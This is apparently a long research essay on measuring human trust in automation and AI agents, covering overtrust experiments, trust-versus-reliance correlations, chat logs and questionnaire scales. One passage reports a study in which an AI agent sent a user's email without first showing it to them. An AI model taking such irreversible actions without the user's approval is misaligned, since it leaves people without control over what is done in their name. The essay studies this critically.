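In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant in an ordinary navigation task, then used artificial smoke and fire alarms to suggest that the building was on fire. All 26 participants chose to follow the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In a further test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not take the safe way out, through the door they had entered.

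The experiment shows that people can still rely on a machine under pressure after a bad experience with it. It is weaker evidence of how much they trusted it. Everybody followed the robot, so their choices cannot be used to rank their trust, even if some had full faith in it and others followed because they saw no better option and had no time to think. The experiment also did not test the same decision in calm conditions, so nobody can tell whether the emergency made people more or less willing to follow.

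The result also does not rule out that some people would refuse to follow the robot after seeing it perform badly. Thirteen people had seen it do so. If one in five such people would refuse, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about 5% of the time.

In a later talk about the work, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Robinette's co-author Alan Wagner (2024) said that people tend to overtrust robots, "relying on them when they should not". That phrase describes overreliance, which need not mean overtrust, as with the crew of the *Royal Majesty*. People who believe their building is on fire are vulnerable, but they may also be too frightened to assess the robot at all.

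### Twenty students and an agent that sends email

A person's trust ratings for the same system can also vary from task to task. *Assistant or Actor* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) reports a study of 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech who used OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. Each completed five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each one. The table gives the stakes the researchers assigned to each task and the students' mean ratings.

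| Task | Stakes | Perceived success | Trust | Wish to approve actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

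The email task stands out because the agent sent the message without showing it to the student, and all 20 students mentioned this when they described what was confusing or risky about the task. One admitted having asked for the email to be sent, but still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, where users accept the quality of the work but wish the agent had got their authorisation before acting.

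The researchers compared the tasks with a Friedman test, which uses only the order of each student's five ratings. Both trust (p = .003) and the wish to approve (p < .001) differed significantly between tasks. The effect size, Kendall's W, runs from 0, when people do not agree at all on the order of the tasks, to 1, when they all rank them identically. It was .20 for trust and .44 for approval, so the students agreed only modestly about which tasks deserved more trust, and somewhat more about which called for approval.

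Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust fell because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone do not have this effect. They point out that the submission check had the highest stakes but trust ratings close to those of the low-stakes tasks. However, their task list marks the submission check as irreversible too. They explain the difference by control, since the agent only identified a file and the student could verify it before submitting. That is plausible, but it means the submission check exposed students to less danger than its label implies. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate irreversibility from visibility or from the kind of action.

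Some of the fall in trust could simply be a response to worse work. Students also thought the agent had done the email task less well, with a mean success rating in the table of 3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks. All the students did the tasks in the same order, so the email always came second, when they had seen the agent do only one other task.

With 20 participants, small differences mean very little. The trust means for the other four tasks lie between 3.80 and 3.95, a gap of three rating points in total across the group, so a single student could have reversed the order. If the ratings are treated as ordinary numbers, the 95% confidence interval for trust in the email task runs from about 2.7 to 3.5. The direct comparisons are more informative because each student rated every task. Trust was significantly lower for email than for finding the deadline, comparing offers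 and checking the submission, with effect sizes (r) between .57 and .64. The participants were all computer science students at one university, so the size of the drop among office workers or doctors is unknown. It is also unknown for an agent that asks before it sends.

The stakes were partly imagined, since the students knew that the documents were synthetic and the email went to a test account. Pochampally and colleagues argue that real stakes would strengthen the reaction. They may be right about trust, but people can ask for approval steps on a questionnaire without spending the time and attention those steps take at work. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let a plainly dangerous command through when they could have stopped it. The students' ratings show that they wanted to be asked before the agent sent an email, but the study did not test how carefully they would have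 read it.

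## How closely reliance follows trust

People who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed how well the two agree and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. They use "dependence" for reliance in the broad sense, which covers accepting a warning as well as leaving an autopilot switched on. Many researchers use reliance as a measure of trust, but counting how often someone follows a machine's advice could replace questionnaires only if more trusting people almost always relied on the machine more.

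Patton (2023) had already reviewed these correlations in her doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. She found 14 articles that contained both a trust questionnaire and a record of what people did. The average correlation between trust ratings and reliance was small, at .15, and individual results ran from −.23 to .71. Elsewhere she puts the average at .13, and weighting the 25 correlations in her table by the number of participants gives just over .16.

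A correlation of .15 means that trust ratings account for about 2% of the variance in reliance. If trust and reliance both follow a normal distribution, the participant who reports more trust also relies more in about 55% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The apparent exception, a correlation of .71, comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six operators. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .97, which includes every other result in the table. Another correlation from the same publication, also based on six people, was −.16. The three correlations from Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, based on 18 operators, were all slightly negative.

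The average has several weaknesses. Chien and colleagues (2020) supplied five of the correlations and about half of the participants. One paper reported a significant correlation with reliance in the narrow sense but gave no figure for a non-significant one with compliance, and this omission may have raised the average slightly. Patton also had to leave out many papers because they did not report the necessary statistics.

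Noisy measurements could be hiding a stronger relationship. Psychologists have a standard formula for this:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(c₁ × c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the consistencies of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect repeatability. If trust questionnaires and counts of reliance each had a consistency of .7, an observed correlation of .15 would imply a true correlation of about .21. Noise alone could reduce a true correlation of .7 to .15 only if both measures had a consistency of about .2.

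### Differences between people and changes within one person

Trust and reliance can be closely connected within each person even when the correlation between them across people is low. In an invented example, Ida and Tom rate their trust in the agent from 1 to 7 on three days, and a log records the share of the agent's changes that each of them accepts without review.

| | Monday | Wednesday | Friday |
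|---|---|---|---|
| Ida's trust | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ida's unreviewed changes | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Tom's trust | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Tom's unreviewed changes | 20% | 30% | 40% |

For each of them, one more point of trust goes with ten more percentage points of reliance. But Tom trusts the agent more than Ida on average and relies on it less. Their behaviour fits the equation

reliance = personal baseline + 10 × trust

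with baselines that differ by 60 points. Tom may be a better programmer, or have more time to read code. A correlation across people mixes such differences with the effect of trust, and if the baselines vary enough it can be close to zero or negative.

Lee's doctoral dissertation on the pasteurisation plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments in which operators repeatedly rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in manual control. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, Lee modelled operators' use of the automatic controllers over time, based on trust, self-confidence and a bias for each individual. The model accounted for at least 60% of the variation. It probably did so well partly because it also used past use to predict later use, and people tend to carry on as before.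 Still, trust seems to have been much more informative once the model allowed for self-confidence and each operator's habits.

In experiments that vary how reliable the automation is, Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased dependence. It makes sense that both rise when a machine improves. The factor of two is harder to interpret, because it requires putting ratings and behaviour on a common scale, and the points on a rating scale may not be evenly spaced. The rise in both also doesn't prove that trust caused the reliance, since better performance could raise each separately.

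People's behaviour sometimes changes when their trust ratings do not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, showed people online pictures of blue and orange squares, in which one colour outnumbered the other 51 to 49, and asked which colour had more squares. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated recommendation and then gave a final answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100% for 40 participants and fell from 100% to 50% for another 40. Every ten trials, participants rated their trust and self-confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

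Holland and colleagues counted how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own first answer. This is better than counting agreement, which would include cases where someone had already reached the same answer alone. For numerical judgements, Scharowski and colleagues mention a graded measure of the same kind, called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

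Someone who first values a house at €200,000, sees a recommendation of €300,000 and settles on €250,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

Trust ratings did not change detectably in either group. Switching tended to increase as the aid improved and to decrease as it got worse, by about two or three percentage points per block of 50 trials. The two trends differed significantly, though neither was significant on its own. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge how well they were doing. Perhaps some saw that a particular recommendation was wrong and rejected it without changing their general opinion of the aid.

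The researchers recruited 139 people and excluded those whose first answers were less than 56.7% correct, reasoning that they were probably not paying attention. This is reasonable, but people who are bad at a task have the most to gain from help, and the experiment doesn't show how attentive but unskilled people would have behaved.

Trust and reliance can also recover at different speeds. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people worked with an AI before, during and after a phase in which it made errors. After that phase, the joint performance of people and AI returned to its original level, as did people's self-reported reliance on the AI, but their trust ratings stayed lower. On average, then, people reported about the same reliance at two levels of trust, and a researcher with only the reliance data would have missed the drop in trust.

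### Other causes of reliance

Self-confidence is the best-known reason why people with equal trust in automation behave differently. Researchers often subtract a person's confidence in doing the task by hand from their trust in the automation, and predict that the person will use the automation more when the difference is larger. An expert who rates her trust at 6 and her self-confidence at 7 will then tend to work by hand, while a beginner who rates his at 4 and 2 will tend to use the automation, even though he trusts it less than she does.

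Patton tested how trust and self-confidence relate to reliance in three experiments. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse, and those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. The second, in which people had to detect hostile ships, gave a similar result, but she collected ratings only at the end, so she could not track how they changed as the task became harder. In the third, changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence influenced automation use. This difference seems to be a useful predictor, although it treats a point of trust as equal to a point of self-confidence. If each scale only ranks responses, the difference has no definite meaning.

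A person's actual skill may matter less than their opinion of it. Patton describes a study by Riley (1995) that found no correlation between how accurately people did the task by hand and how much they used the automation. Their self-confidence did influence use, but it did not accurately reflect their competence. Training can also change self-confidence. Moray and colleagues (2000) found that operators were more confident in their own performance if they had done the task manually before doing it with automation. Two training courses could therefore produce different levels of reliance in people who trust the machine equally.

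Workload is usually defined as the mental effort a task requires relative to what the person has available. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a harder task can affect reliance in two opposite ways. People may rely on the automation more because they find the task difficult, even when they would do better alone. But the automation may also make more errors on hard cases, and people who notice them may trust it less and rely on it less. Patton likewise cites several experiments in which reliance rose with difficulty and a couple in which it fell.

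Her own results suggest that people respond to difficulty only when they notice it. Making the warehouse task harder changed neither how much people used the automation nor their self-confidence. In the ship task, which had four levels of difficulty, use differed between the easiest and the hardest. The third experiment found an effect of perceived workload.

In a US Army study of 17 active-duty aviators, workload predicted some kinds of automation use better than trust did. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had each aviator complete four five-minute trials on a simulator with four simultaneous tasks. Automation was available for every task and was 70% or 90% reliable. Aviators could switch it on themselves, and a prompt suggested it when their performance dropped. Before the trials, they filled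 in a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in another on their trust in this system.

Neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators used the automation, whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they followed prompts. Use did not differ significantly between 70% and 90% reliable automation. Aviators followed prompts more often when they reported a higher workload. The type of task mattered most for switching the automation on unprompted. Each task came up 68 times in total, and aviators switched the automation on unprompted 59 times for managing resources, 51 times for tracking a target, 25 times for communications and 24 times for monitoring the system.

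Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour, but there are two reasons to be careful. The study could easily have missed a connection as weak as Patton's average, because with 17 people a simple correlation would have to reach about .48 to be statistically significant. The questionnaire also covered the automation as a whole, while the aviators decided task by task. Ajzen and Fishbein's work on attitudes would predict a weak relationship from that mismatch alone.

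Time pressure affects reliance partly through workload, but it can also stop people from acting on a decision they have already made. Lee and See give the example of operators who want to use a machine but have no time to engage it. In the reverse case, which is more dangerous, someone has lost trust in a machine but has no time to take over from it. In both cases, the log records what was quickest for the person to do.

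Switching also takes effort. Patton cites research in which people who could choose between levels of automation tended to pick one and stay with it. In an experiment by Harris and colleagues (1995), participants with seven hours of training changed levels more often than newcomers, in part because they found switching easier. Suppose an automatic pump controller gets worse during a shift and two operators lose the same amount of trust in it. The trained operator switches to manual, but the novice, who is still unsure of the controls, leaves the controller running, so only the trained operator's reliance changes.

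Rules and orders can remove the connection between trust and reliance. If an airline requires its crews to use the autopilot above a certain altitude, they will all use it there, and their use cannot correlate with their trust. Less strict rules would weaken the connection. Patton cites an earlier review proposing that trust and reliance are less closely related when operators have less freedom to decide, or cannot judge how much the automation is helping them. The Army's simulator software also allows forced handovers, in which the automation takes over a task without the aviator's consent. Ranes and colleagues measured reliance as time with the automation engaged, so any time spent in that state would count as reliance.

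A person may also be free to refuse a system but have no better option, like the student with a maths problem at 2 AM. Patton describes an operator with so much to do that she must use a system she doesn't trust. The conflict may cause her stress and make her watch the automation more closely, leaving less attention for her other tasks. A colleague who trusts the same system could use it just as much and find the work much easier. Their reliance would be the same, but an employer would still want to know that their trust differed.

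Reliance can also fail to show which machines people trust more. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies at Cameron University on why people rely too little or too much on automated aids. According to Scharowski and colleagues' summary, participants rated some aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them, so measuring reliance alone would have missed the difference in trust.

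Self-confidence could produce this pattern. Suppose a participant rates three aids at 6, 5 and 4, and her own ability at 2. She has reason to follow all three. Another participant who gives the aids the same ratings but rates his own ability at 4.5 has reason to follow only the first two. Reliance would then show whether people rate an aid above their own ability, but it would not distinguish between two aids that are both above it or both below it.

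### Watching the system as a sign of distrust

Some researchers study how closely people monitor a system, on the theory that people watch a system more when they trust it less. Patton found an average correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring, where monitoring was measured by where people looked and for how long, and suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

There is little evidence for this. The figure averages three correlations, two of them from the same 35 people and the third from six people. It leaves out a study by Pak and colleagues (2012) in which people could choose to see additional information before accepting the automation's advice. The correlation in that study was positive (.35), so people who trusted the automation more tended to look more often. Patton excluded the study because asking for information and making sense of it takes more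 effort than a glance. Including it weakens the average to −.14.

Workload can also make reliance a misleading measure of trust. In an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), people looked at the automated task less when their workload increased, presumably because they had less attention to spare, even though their trust had gone down. It would have been wrong to take the reduced watching as a sign of more trust.

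*In the Rough*, an experiment with passengers in a self-driving golf cart, compared several ways of assessing trust and found little to no agreement among them. Physiological, behavioural and questionnaire measures may respond to different things, or change over different periods. In either case, a study's conclusion about who trusts the cart more could depend on which measure the researchers chose.

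### What records of everyday use leave out

Logs of everyday use cover far more people than laboratory experiments do, but they usually contain only people's actions, whereas experiments also record what people say about their trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examines 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to an answer from an AI model, drawn from one collection of conversations that people had shared publicly and another that users had agreed to contribute. The researchers used a language model to classify the replies. A reply counted as checking if the user asked "Are you sure?", as challenging if the user offered a correction, and as accepting if the user carried on without doing either.

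Of the 368,644 replies to a claim or recommendation that someone could check, 28.7% questioned the answer by checking or challenging it. The other 71.3% may not all reflect trust, because the records do not show whether someone used a search engine in another window. A user who did so and found that the answer was right would probably have carried on, as would one who simply believed the answer or one who didn't care whether it was true. The language model would then have counted all three replies as accepting.

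The analysis also leaves out answers to which nobody replied, so it misses both people who gave up on the AI in disgust and people who left because they had what they needed. The labels are uncertain too, because a single human reviewer checked a sample and judged 89% of "checking" labels and 92% of "challenging" labels correct, and nobody measured how many cases of either kind the model had missed.

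In the most scrutinized tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with writing. Ranking users by scrutiny would therefore make people who want help with writing look more trusting. They may be, but a programmer whose code crashes also learns quickly that an answer was wrong, while someone with a mediocre cover letter may never find out.

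In the same data, users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer after questioning the previous one than after accepting it. Most of this difference arose because some conversations contain much more questioning than others, rather than because one doubt led to another. When the researchers removed stable differences between conversations, the association fell to −2.9 points. In longer conversations it was positive but fairly small, between 2.7 and 7.6 points depending on the method. As with Ida's and Tom's baselines, it is not possible to tell from the logs whether some conversations contain more questioning because of distrust, the difficulty of the subject or the user's habits.

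Users often had little to inspect. The AI appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The records also do not include clicks, so a user who followed a link and read the source looks the same as one who ignored it.

Records of AI agents have similar gaps. When Ida approves a command, the log records her approval but not what she would have done without the agent's suggestion. Holland and colleagues could identify changes of mind because participants answered before they saw the advice, whereas Ida sees the agent's proposal first in a permission prompt. The commands that Claude Code users approve may include ones they would have typed themselves, ones they read and found harmless, and ones they never looked at. Only the last group involves much reliance on the agent's judgement, and we can't tell how large it is from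 the approval rate.

Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent run without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. Self-confidence may help explain this. Practice can teach people what the agent does well and make them better at spotting and correcting its mistakes. An experienced programmer may let the agent work because she trusts it with the task, or because she is confident that she can step in if it goes wrong. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask her about both her trust and her confidence, preferably before the agent starts and again after it has made a mistake.

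## What trust questionnaires measure, and at what level

Most researchers use questionnaires to measure how much people trust a machine. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. The most popular questionnaire is a list of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in a journal in 2000. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues had explained how they built it in a 1998 report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*.

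### From words to a score

Earlier questionnaires were based on their designers' theories of trust, but Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by the word. They collected 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauruses, then dropped and added some with the help of seven graduate students of English or linguistics. Next, 120 people rated how closely each remaining word was related to trust or to distrust. The researchers kept 30 words, half positive and half negative. Another 30 people then rated how similar the words were in each of the 435 possible pairs. Some participants thought about trust in general, some about trust between people, and some about trust in automated systems.

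A cluster analysis grouped the words by similarity, and the researchers turned the groups for automated systems into statements. "Beware" became "I am wary of the system". "The system is reliable" represents a group of six words that includes "reliability", "promise" and "love".

People mark each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, and the other seven express trust, for example that it is dependable. To get a single number, researchers subtract each of the first five marks from 8, so that a 2 for "deceptive" becomes a 6, and then average all 12:

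score = [5 × (8 − D) + 7 × T] / 12

Here D is the person's average mark for the five distrust statements and T is their average for the seven trust statements.

This makes sense if distrust is simply a lack of trust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it is, because the more closely people related a word to trust, the more negatively they related it to distrust. For automated systems, the correlation between the two sets of average ratings was −.95. But each data point is a word, and different people rated the words for trust and for distrust. The result shows that English speakers consider trust and distrust opposite in meaning. Nobody in the study rated an actual machine, so the result doesn't show that people who trust a machine more also distrust it less.

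Jian and colleagues called their scale "proposed" and suggested validating it by making an automated system worse and checking whether people both relied on it less and rated it lower. The reviewers of the HRI Scale Database found no validity test in the original publication. They also noted that participants had judged single words and that it was unclear whether anyone had tested the finished statements.

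### Whether trust and distrust are one dimension

Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, and filled in the questionnaire after each. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

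The answers clearly distinguished good systems from bad ones. The average score on the trust statements was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and 4.10 for the good car and 2.06 for the bad one. Distrust scores were higher for the bad systems.

The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a model reproduces the correlations between answers to different statements. In each model, a certain number of underlying quantities, called factors, produce the answers. The table compares a model with one factor to a model with separate factors for trust and distrust, using three standard measures of fit.

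| Measure of fit | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | At most .08 | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | At least .95 | .887 | .952 |

The two-factor model fits much better, though it still misses the desired value on one measure. An earlier validation by Spain and colleagues (2008) also found two factors. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate scores for trust and distrust.

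In their data, the correlation between the two scores was −.70, much weaker than the −.95 that Jian and colleagues found for words. Even −.70 probably overstates how closely trust and distrust are connected. The bad systems lowered trust and raised distrust, so combining the ratings of good and bad systems makes the correlation more negative. The published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of about −.45 among people who watched the same video.

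If trust and distrust can vary separately, how a single score ranks people may depend on how many statements of each kind the questionnaire happens to include. Suppose Ida averages 6 on the trust statements and 4.8 on the distrust statements, because she finds the agent very capable but worries about what it does with her data. Tom is lukewarm and averages 4 on trust and 2.2 on distrust. The usual formula gives Ida 4.83 and Tom 4.75, so Ida appears to trust the agent slightly more. But the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues has seven trust statements and five distrust statements. If the two sets counted equally, Ida would get 4.6 and Tom 4.9, reversing their order.

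The answers support a partial order. Someone with higher trust and lower distrust than Tom can be ranked above him, but Ida is higher on both, so ranking her against him requires deciding how much each should count.

A single score also puts people without an opinion near the middle of the scale. Someone who has never used the agent might mark every statement 1 because they have seen no sign of either reliability or deceit. The formula gives this person a score of 3.5.

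### Whether the wording creates the second dimension

The separate distrust factor may only reflect negative wording, since all five distrust statements are negative and all seven trust statements are positive. Some people misread negative statements or stop paying attention to them. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and mention that similar factors have appeared in questionnaires on usability and the appearance of websites. They argue that trust differs from these cases because there is a theoretical reason to separate it from distrust. Sociologists and management scholars have long argued that distrust involves fear and wariness, not just a lack of confidence.

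They also report that trust and distrust were connected with different emotions. Trust correlated at .41 with positive feelings while watching the videos, and distrust at −.17. For negative feelings, the correlations were −.32 with trust and .46 with distrust. If distrust were trust reversed, the two correlations in each pair should be equal in size and opposite in sign.

But some people tend to give high marks to any statement. This habit would make positive correlations stronger and negative ones weaker, which is the pattern in both pairs. It would also weaken the negative correlation between trust and distrust. The evidence about emotions therefore doesn't rule out that this habit, rather than two attitudes, produced at least part of the difference.

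Scharowski and colleagues' example of someone with high trust and high distrust is a person who uses a chatbot to write poems but always checks its scientific references. These two attitudes may be toward different things, because trust is relative to a goal, and the chatbot serves one of this person's goals well and another badly. Separate questionnaires about poems and references might each produce a simple scale from distrust to trust. Ida is a better example if she has both attitudes toward the same job, for instance because she expects the agent to convert her table correctly but suspects that it will send a copy elsewhere.

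For practical purposes, reporting two scores is the safer choice, since a reader can combine them later but can't recover them from the average.

### The three-item version

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found the same two factors but kept the single score. In their first two studies, 540 people read a short story about an AI system, such as an assistant that recommends phone plans. In one version, the recommended plan had poor reception and the customer was stuck with it for six months. In another, the assistant had placed sponsored plans at the top of its list without saying so. People gave much lower trust scores to systems that had performed badly or behaved dishonestly.

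The scores were also closely related to whether people said they would use the system. Demographic details, general tendencies to trust and the version of the story explained between 32% and 64% of the variance in these intentions. Adding the trust score raised this to between 70% and 88%. By contrast, trust ratings explain only about 2% of the variance in actual reliance in the experiments Patton reviewed. The way intentions were measured helps explain the difference. McGrath and colleagues' participants answered both sets of questions about the same story in one sitting, and a person who has just written that they trust a system will probably also write that they would follow its recommendation. They also had no other tasks to do and did not risk losing a database.

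Twelve questions take too long to ask while someone is working, so researchers usually wait until the task is over. McGrath and colleagues therefore chose three statements that agreed especially well with the total score and with people's intentions. They cover being confident in the assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. All three express trust, so the short version avoids combining trust with distrust. McGrath and colleagues note that none of them concerns integrity. The short version still recorded lower trust in the assistant that favoured its sponsors, but a low score does not show whether people thought the assistant incompetent or dishonest.

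Both versions rank the good assistant above the bad one, but the numbers differ. In the third study, 182 people read about the assistant's performance, and each used only one version of the questionnaire. These were the average scores:

| | Bad assistant | Good assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 statements | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| 3 statements | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.56 |

An assistant can be incompetent without being deceptive. Readers who gave it low marks for deceit raised its score on the long version of the questionnaire, because researchers reverse those marks when they calculate the score. A 3.4 in one study and a 2.7 in another could therefore describe the same attitude to the same assistant if the studies used different versions.

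Changing a questionnaire's wording causes similar problems. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they use, for example by changing "the system is dependable" to "the artificial intelligence is dependable". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), on Jian and colleagues' scale, warns that such changes can easily undo a questionnaire's validation. Other researchers write new questionnaires. In *Human and AI Trust*, Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025) present 16 statements for comparing how far non-experts trust medical AI. The statements cover factors that influence trust, such as whether a person understands how the system behaves, so their scores may also differ from those of a questionnaire that asks about trust directly.

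### The four levels of measurement

Whether the differences of 1.60 and 2.56 are meaningful depends on the level at which the scores measure trust. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four levels of measurement by how a researcher could transform the numbers without losing information.

| Level | Permitted transformations of a number *x* | Information preserved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
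| Nominal | Any that keeps different numbers different | Whether two things are the same | Bus routes |
| Ordinal | Any that keeps larger numbers larger | Also which is greater | Places in a race |
| Interval | *ax* + *b*, with *a* above zero | Also how differences compare | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | *ax*, with *a* above zero | Also how many times greater | Length |

A conclusion is meaningful at a given level of measurement only if it stays true under every transformation of the scores permitted at that level. "Ida trusts the agent twice as much as Tom" requires a ratio scale, because adding the same number to both scores would make it false. "Ida's trust fell twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday" requires at least an interval scale. "Ida trusts the agent more today than yesterday" requires only an ordinal scale.

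A meaningful average requires more than the order of the ratings. Suppose two pilots rate two autopilots, A and B, from 1 to 7. Someone then relabels the scale so that 2 stays 2, 3 becomes 5, 4 becomes 6, and 6 becomes 7.

| | First pilot | Second pilot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original marks | 2 | 6 | 4.0 |
| B, original marks | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| A, relabelled | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| B, relabelled | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

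Relabelling the marks keeps the four ratings in the same order but changes which autopilot has the higher average, from A to B. If the marks are only ordinal, both labellings are equally good, so the averages don't show which autopilot the pilots trust more.

Some comparisons of averages are less fragile. If A's ratings, sorted from lowest to highest, are each at least as high as B's in the same position, no order-preserving relabelling can put B ahead. For example, if A's ratings are 3 and 6 and B's are 2 and 4, A always has the higher average. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, the average trust ratings for the good and bad chatbots differed by more than two and a half points, about twice the typical spread within each group. It is hard to imagine a plausible relabelling that would reverse their order. A small relabelling might reverse the order in the study by Pochampally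 and colleagues, where students gave an agent average trust ratings of 3.90 for finding a deadline and 3.85 for planning a schedule.

The same arithmetic applies to the questionnaire score, which is an average of 12 marks. If Ida marks two statements 2 and 6 and Tom marks them 3 and 4, Ida's average is higher, but their order can reverse if the steps between marks are unequal. So even if every statement orders people correctly, the average may not. A researcher who treats the final score as ordinal out of caution has already treated the marks as interval by averaging them. Rasch models address this by estimating positions on a common scale from the pattern of answers.

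### An experiment on the level of trust ratings

Wei, Bolton and Humphrey (2020), in *The level of measurement of trust in automation*, tested which level of measurement people's trust ratings reach. They showed 36 participants 30 simulations of drones. For each simulation, each participant rated their trust in what they saw in three ways: by giving a number, turning a knob and moving a slider.

Stevens's definitions explain why three ratings are useful. If a person's numbers and knob positions both preserve the order of their trust, the simulation with the higher number should also have the higher knob position. If both are interval measures, a straight line should convert one into the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If both are ratio measures, that line should pass through zero.

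Of the 36 participants, 35 showed evidence of ordinal ratings, 34 of interval ratings, and six of ratio ratings. Wei and co-authors conclude that treating trust ratings as ordinal is safest and that treating them as interval is acceptable. Because 30 participants showed no evidence of ratio ratings, the results count against statements such as "people trusted the new drone twice as much".

This is useful evidence against the claim that trust ratings have no stable order. Someone who likes round numbers has little reason to favour the same points on a knob, and with 90 ratings to give, participants would have struggled to remember and copy their earlier answers. Many researchers assume that ratings are interval, but Wei and co-authors at least tested that assumption. The experiment also supports Lee and See's statement that trust can be measured consistently, if "consistently" means that the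 same person gives similar ratings of the same thing.

Consistent answers are weaker evidence about trust, though. Suppose Ida's trust in three drones rises in equal steps, at levels 1, 2 and 3. If she tends to exaggerate at the top of any scale, she might rate them 1, 4 and 9 and turn the knob to 10, 40 and 90 degrees. A straight line fits the two sets of ratings perfectly, so she would seem to use an interval scale, but her numbers turn equal steps in trust into steps of 3 and 5. Comparing the numbers with the knob positions can't reveal this distortion because she distorts both in the same way.

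In the experiment's defence, nobody can observe trust, so it is unclear what equal steps in it would be apart from what people report. But this also makes it harder to claim that the ratings measure trust on an interval scale. Researchers could ask participants which of two differences is larger, for example whether their trust rises more from the first drone to the second or from the second to the third. If these judgements were consistent with each other and matched the differences between ratings, there would be better support for treating the ratings as interval.

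The test for ordinal ratings was also lenient, because it required a correlation of only 0.1. If ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, two sets with that correlation put about 53% of pairs of simulations in the same order, compared with 50% for random answers. Participants may have far exceeded the threshold, and the size of their correlations matters more than the number who passed. An employer who wanted to rank five drones by a pilot's trust would need much closer agreement than 53%.

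Participants also watched the simulations without relying on the drones, so they had nothing to lose if a drone failed. Under Lee and See's definition, the situation did not call for trust, and Vereschak and colleagues would say participants rated their confidence rather than their trust. Some may have rated how well each drone performed. Someone who did this carefully with all three devices would pass every test of consistency. The experiment would be more convincing if participants had depended on the drones, for instance by losing pay whenever one they had chosen failed.

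It still seems reasonable to treat the ratings as ordinal when comparing one person's ratings with each other. Most participants' answers did not contradict the convenient assumption that the ratings are also interval. That assumption should do little harm when two groups differ by several points, but conclusions about the size of a change depend heavily on it.

### Why one person's 4 may not match another's

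Wei and co-authors checked whether each participant's own ratings agreed with each other, so their results don't show that different participants used the scale in the same way. A correlation doesn't change if someone adds two points to all their ratings or doubles the distances between them. All 36 participants could have given perfect interval ratings, each with a different starting point and a different unit.

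Suppose we could measure trust directly on a scale from 0 to 100. On the questionnaire, Ida marks a 4 when her trust reaches 40 and a 5 when it reaches 55. Tom marks a 4 when his reaches 60 and a 5 when it reaches 75. If Ida's trust is 56 and Tom's is 65, she marks a 5 and he marks a 4, although he trusts the agent more. Both are consistent and give higher marks for higher trust.

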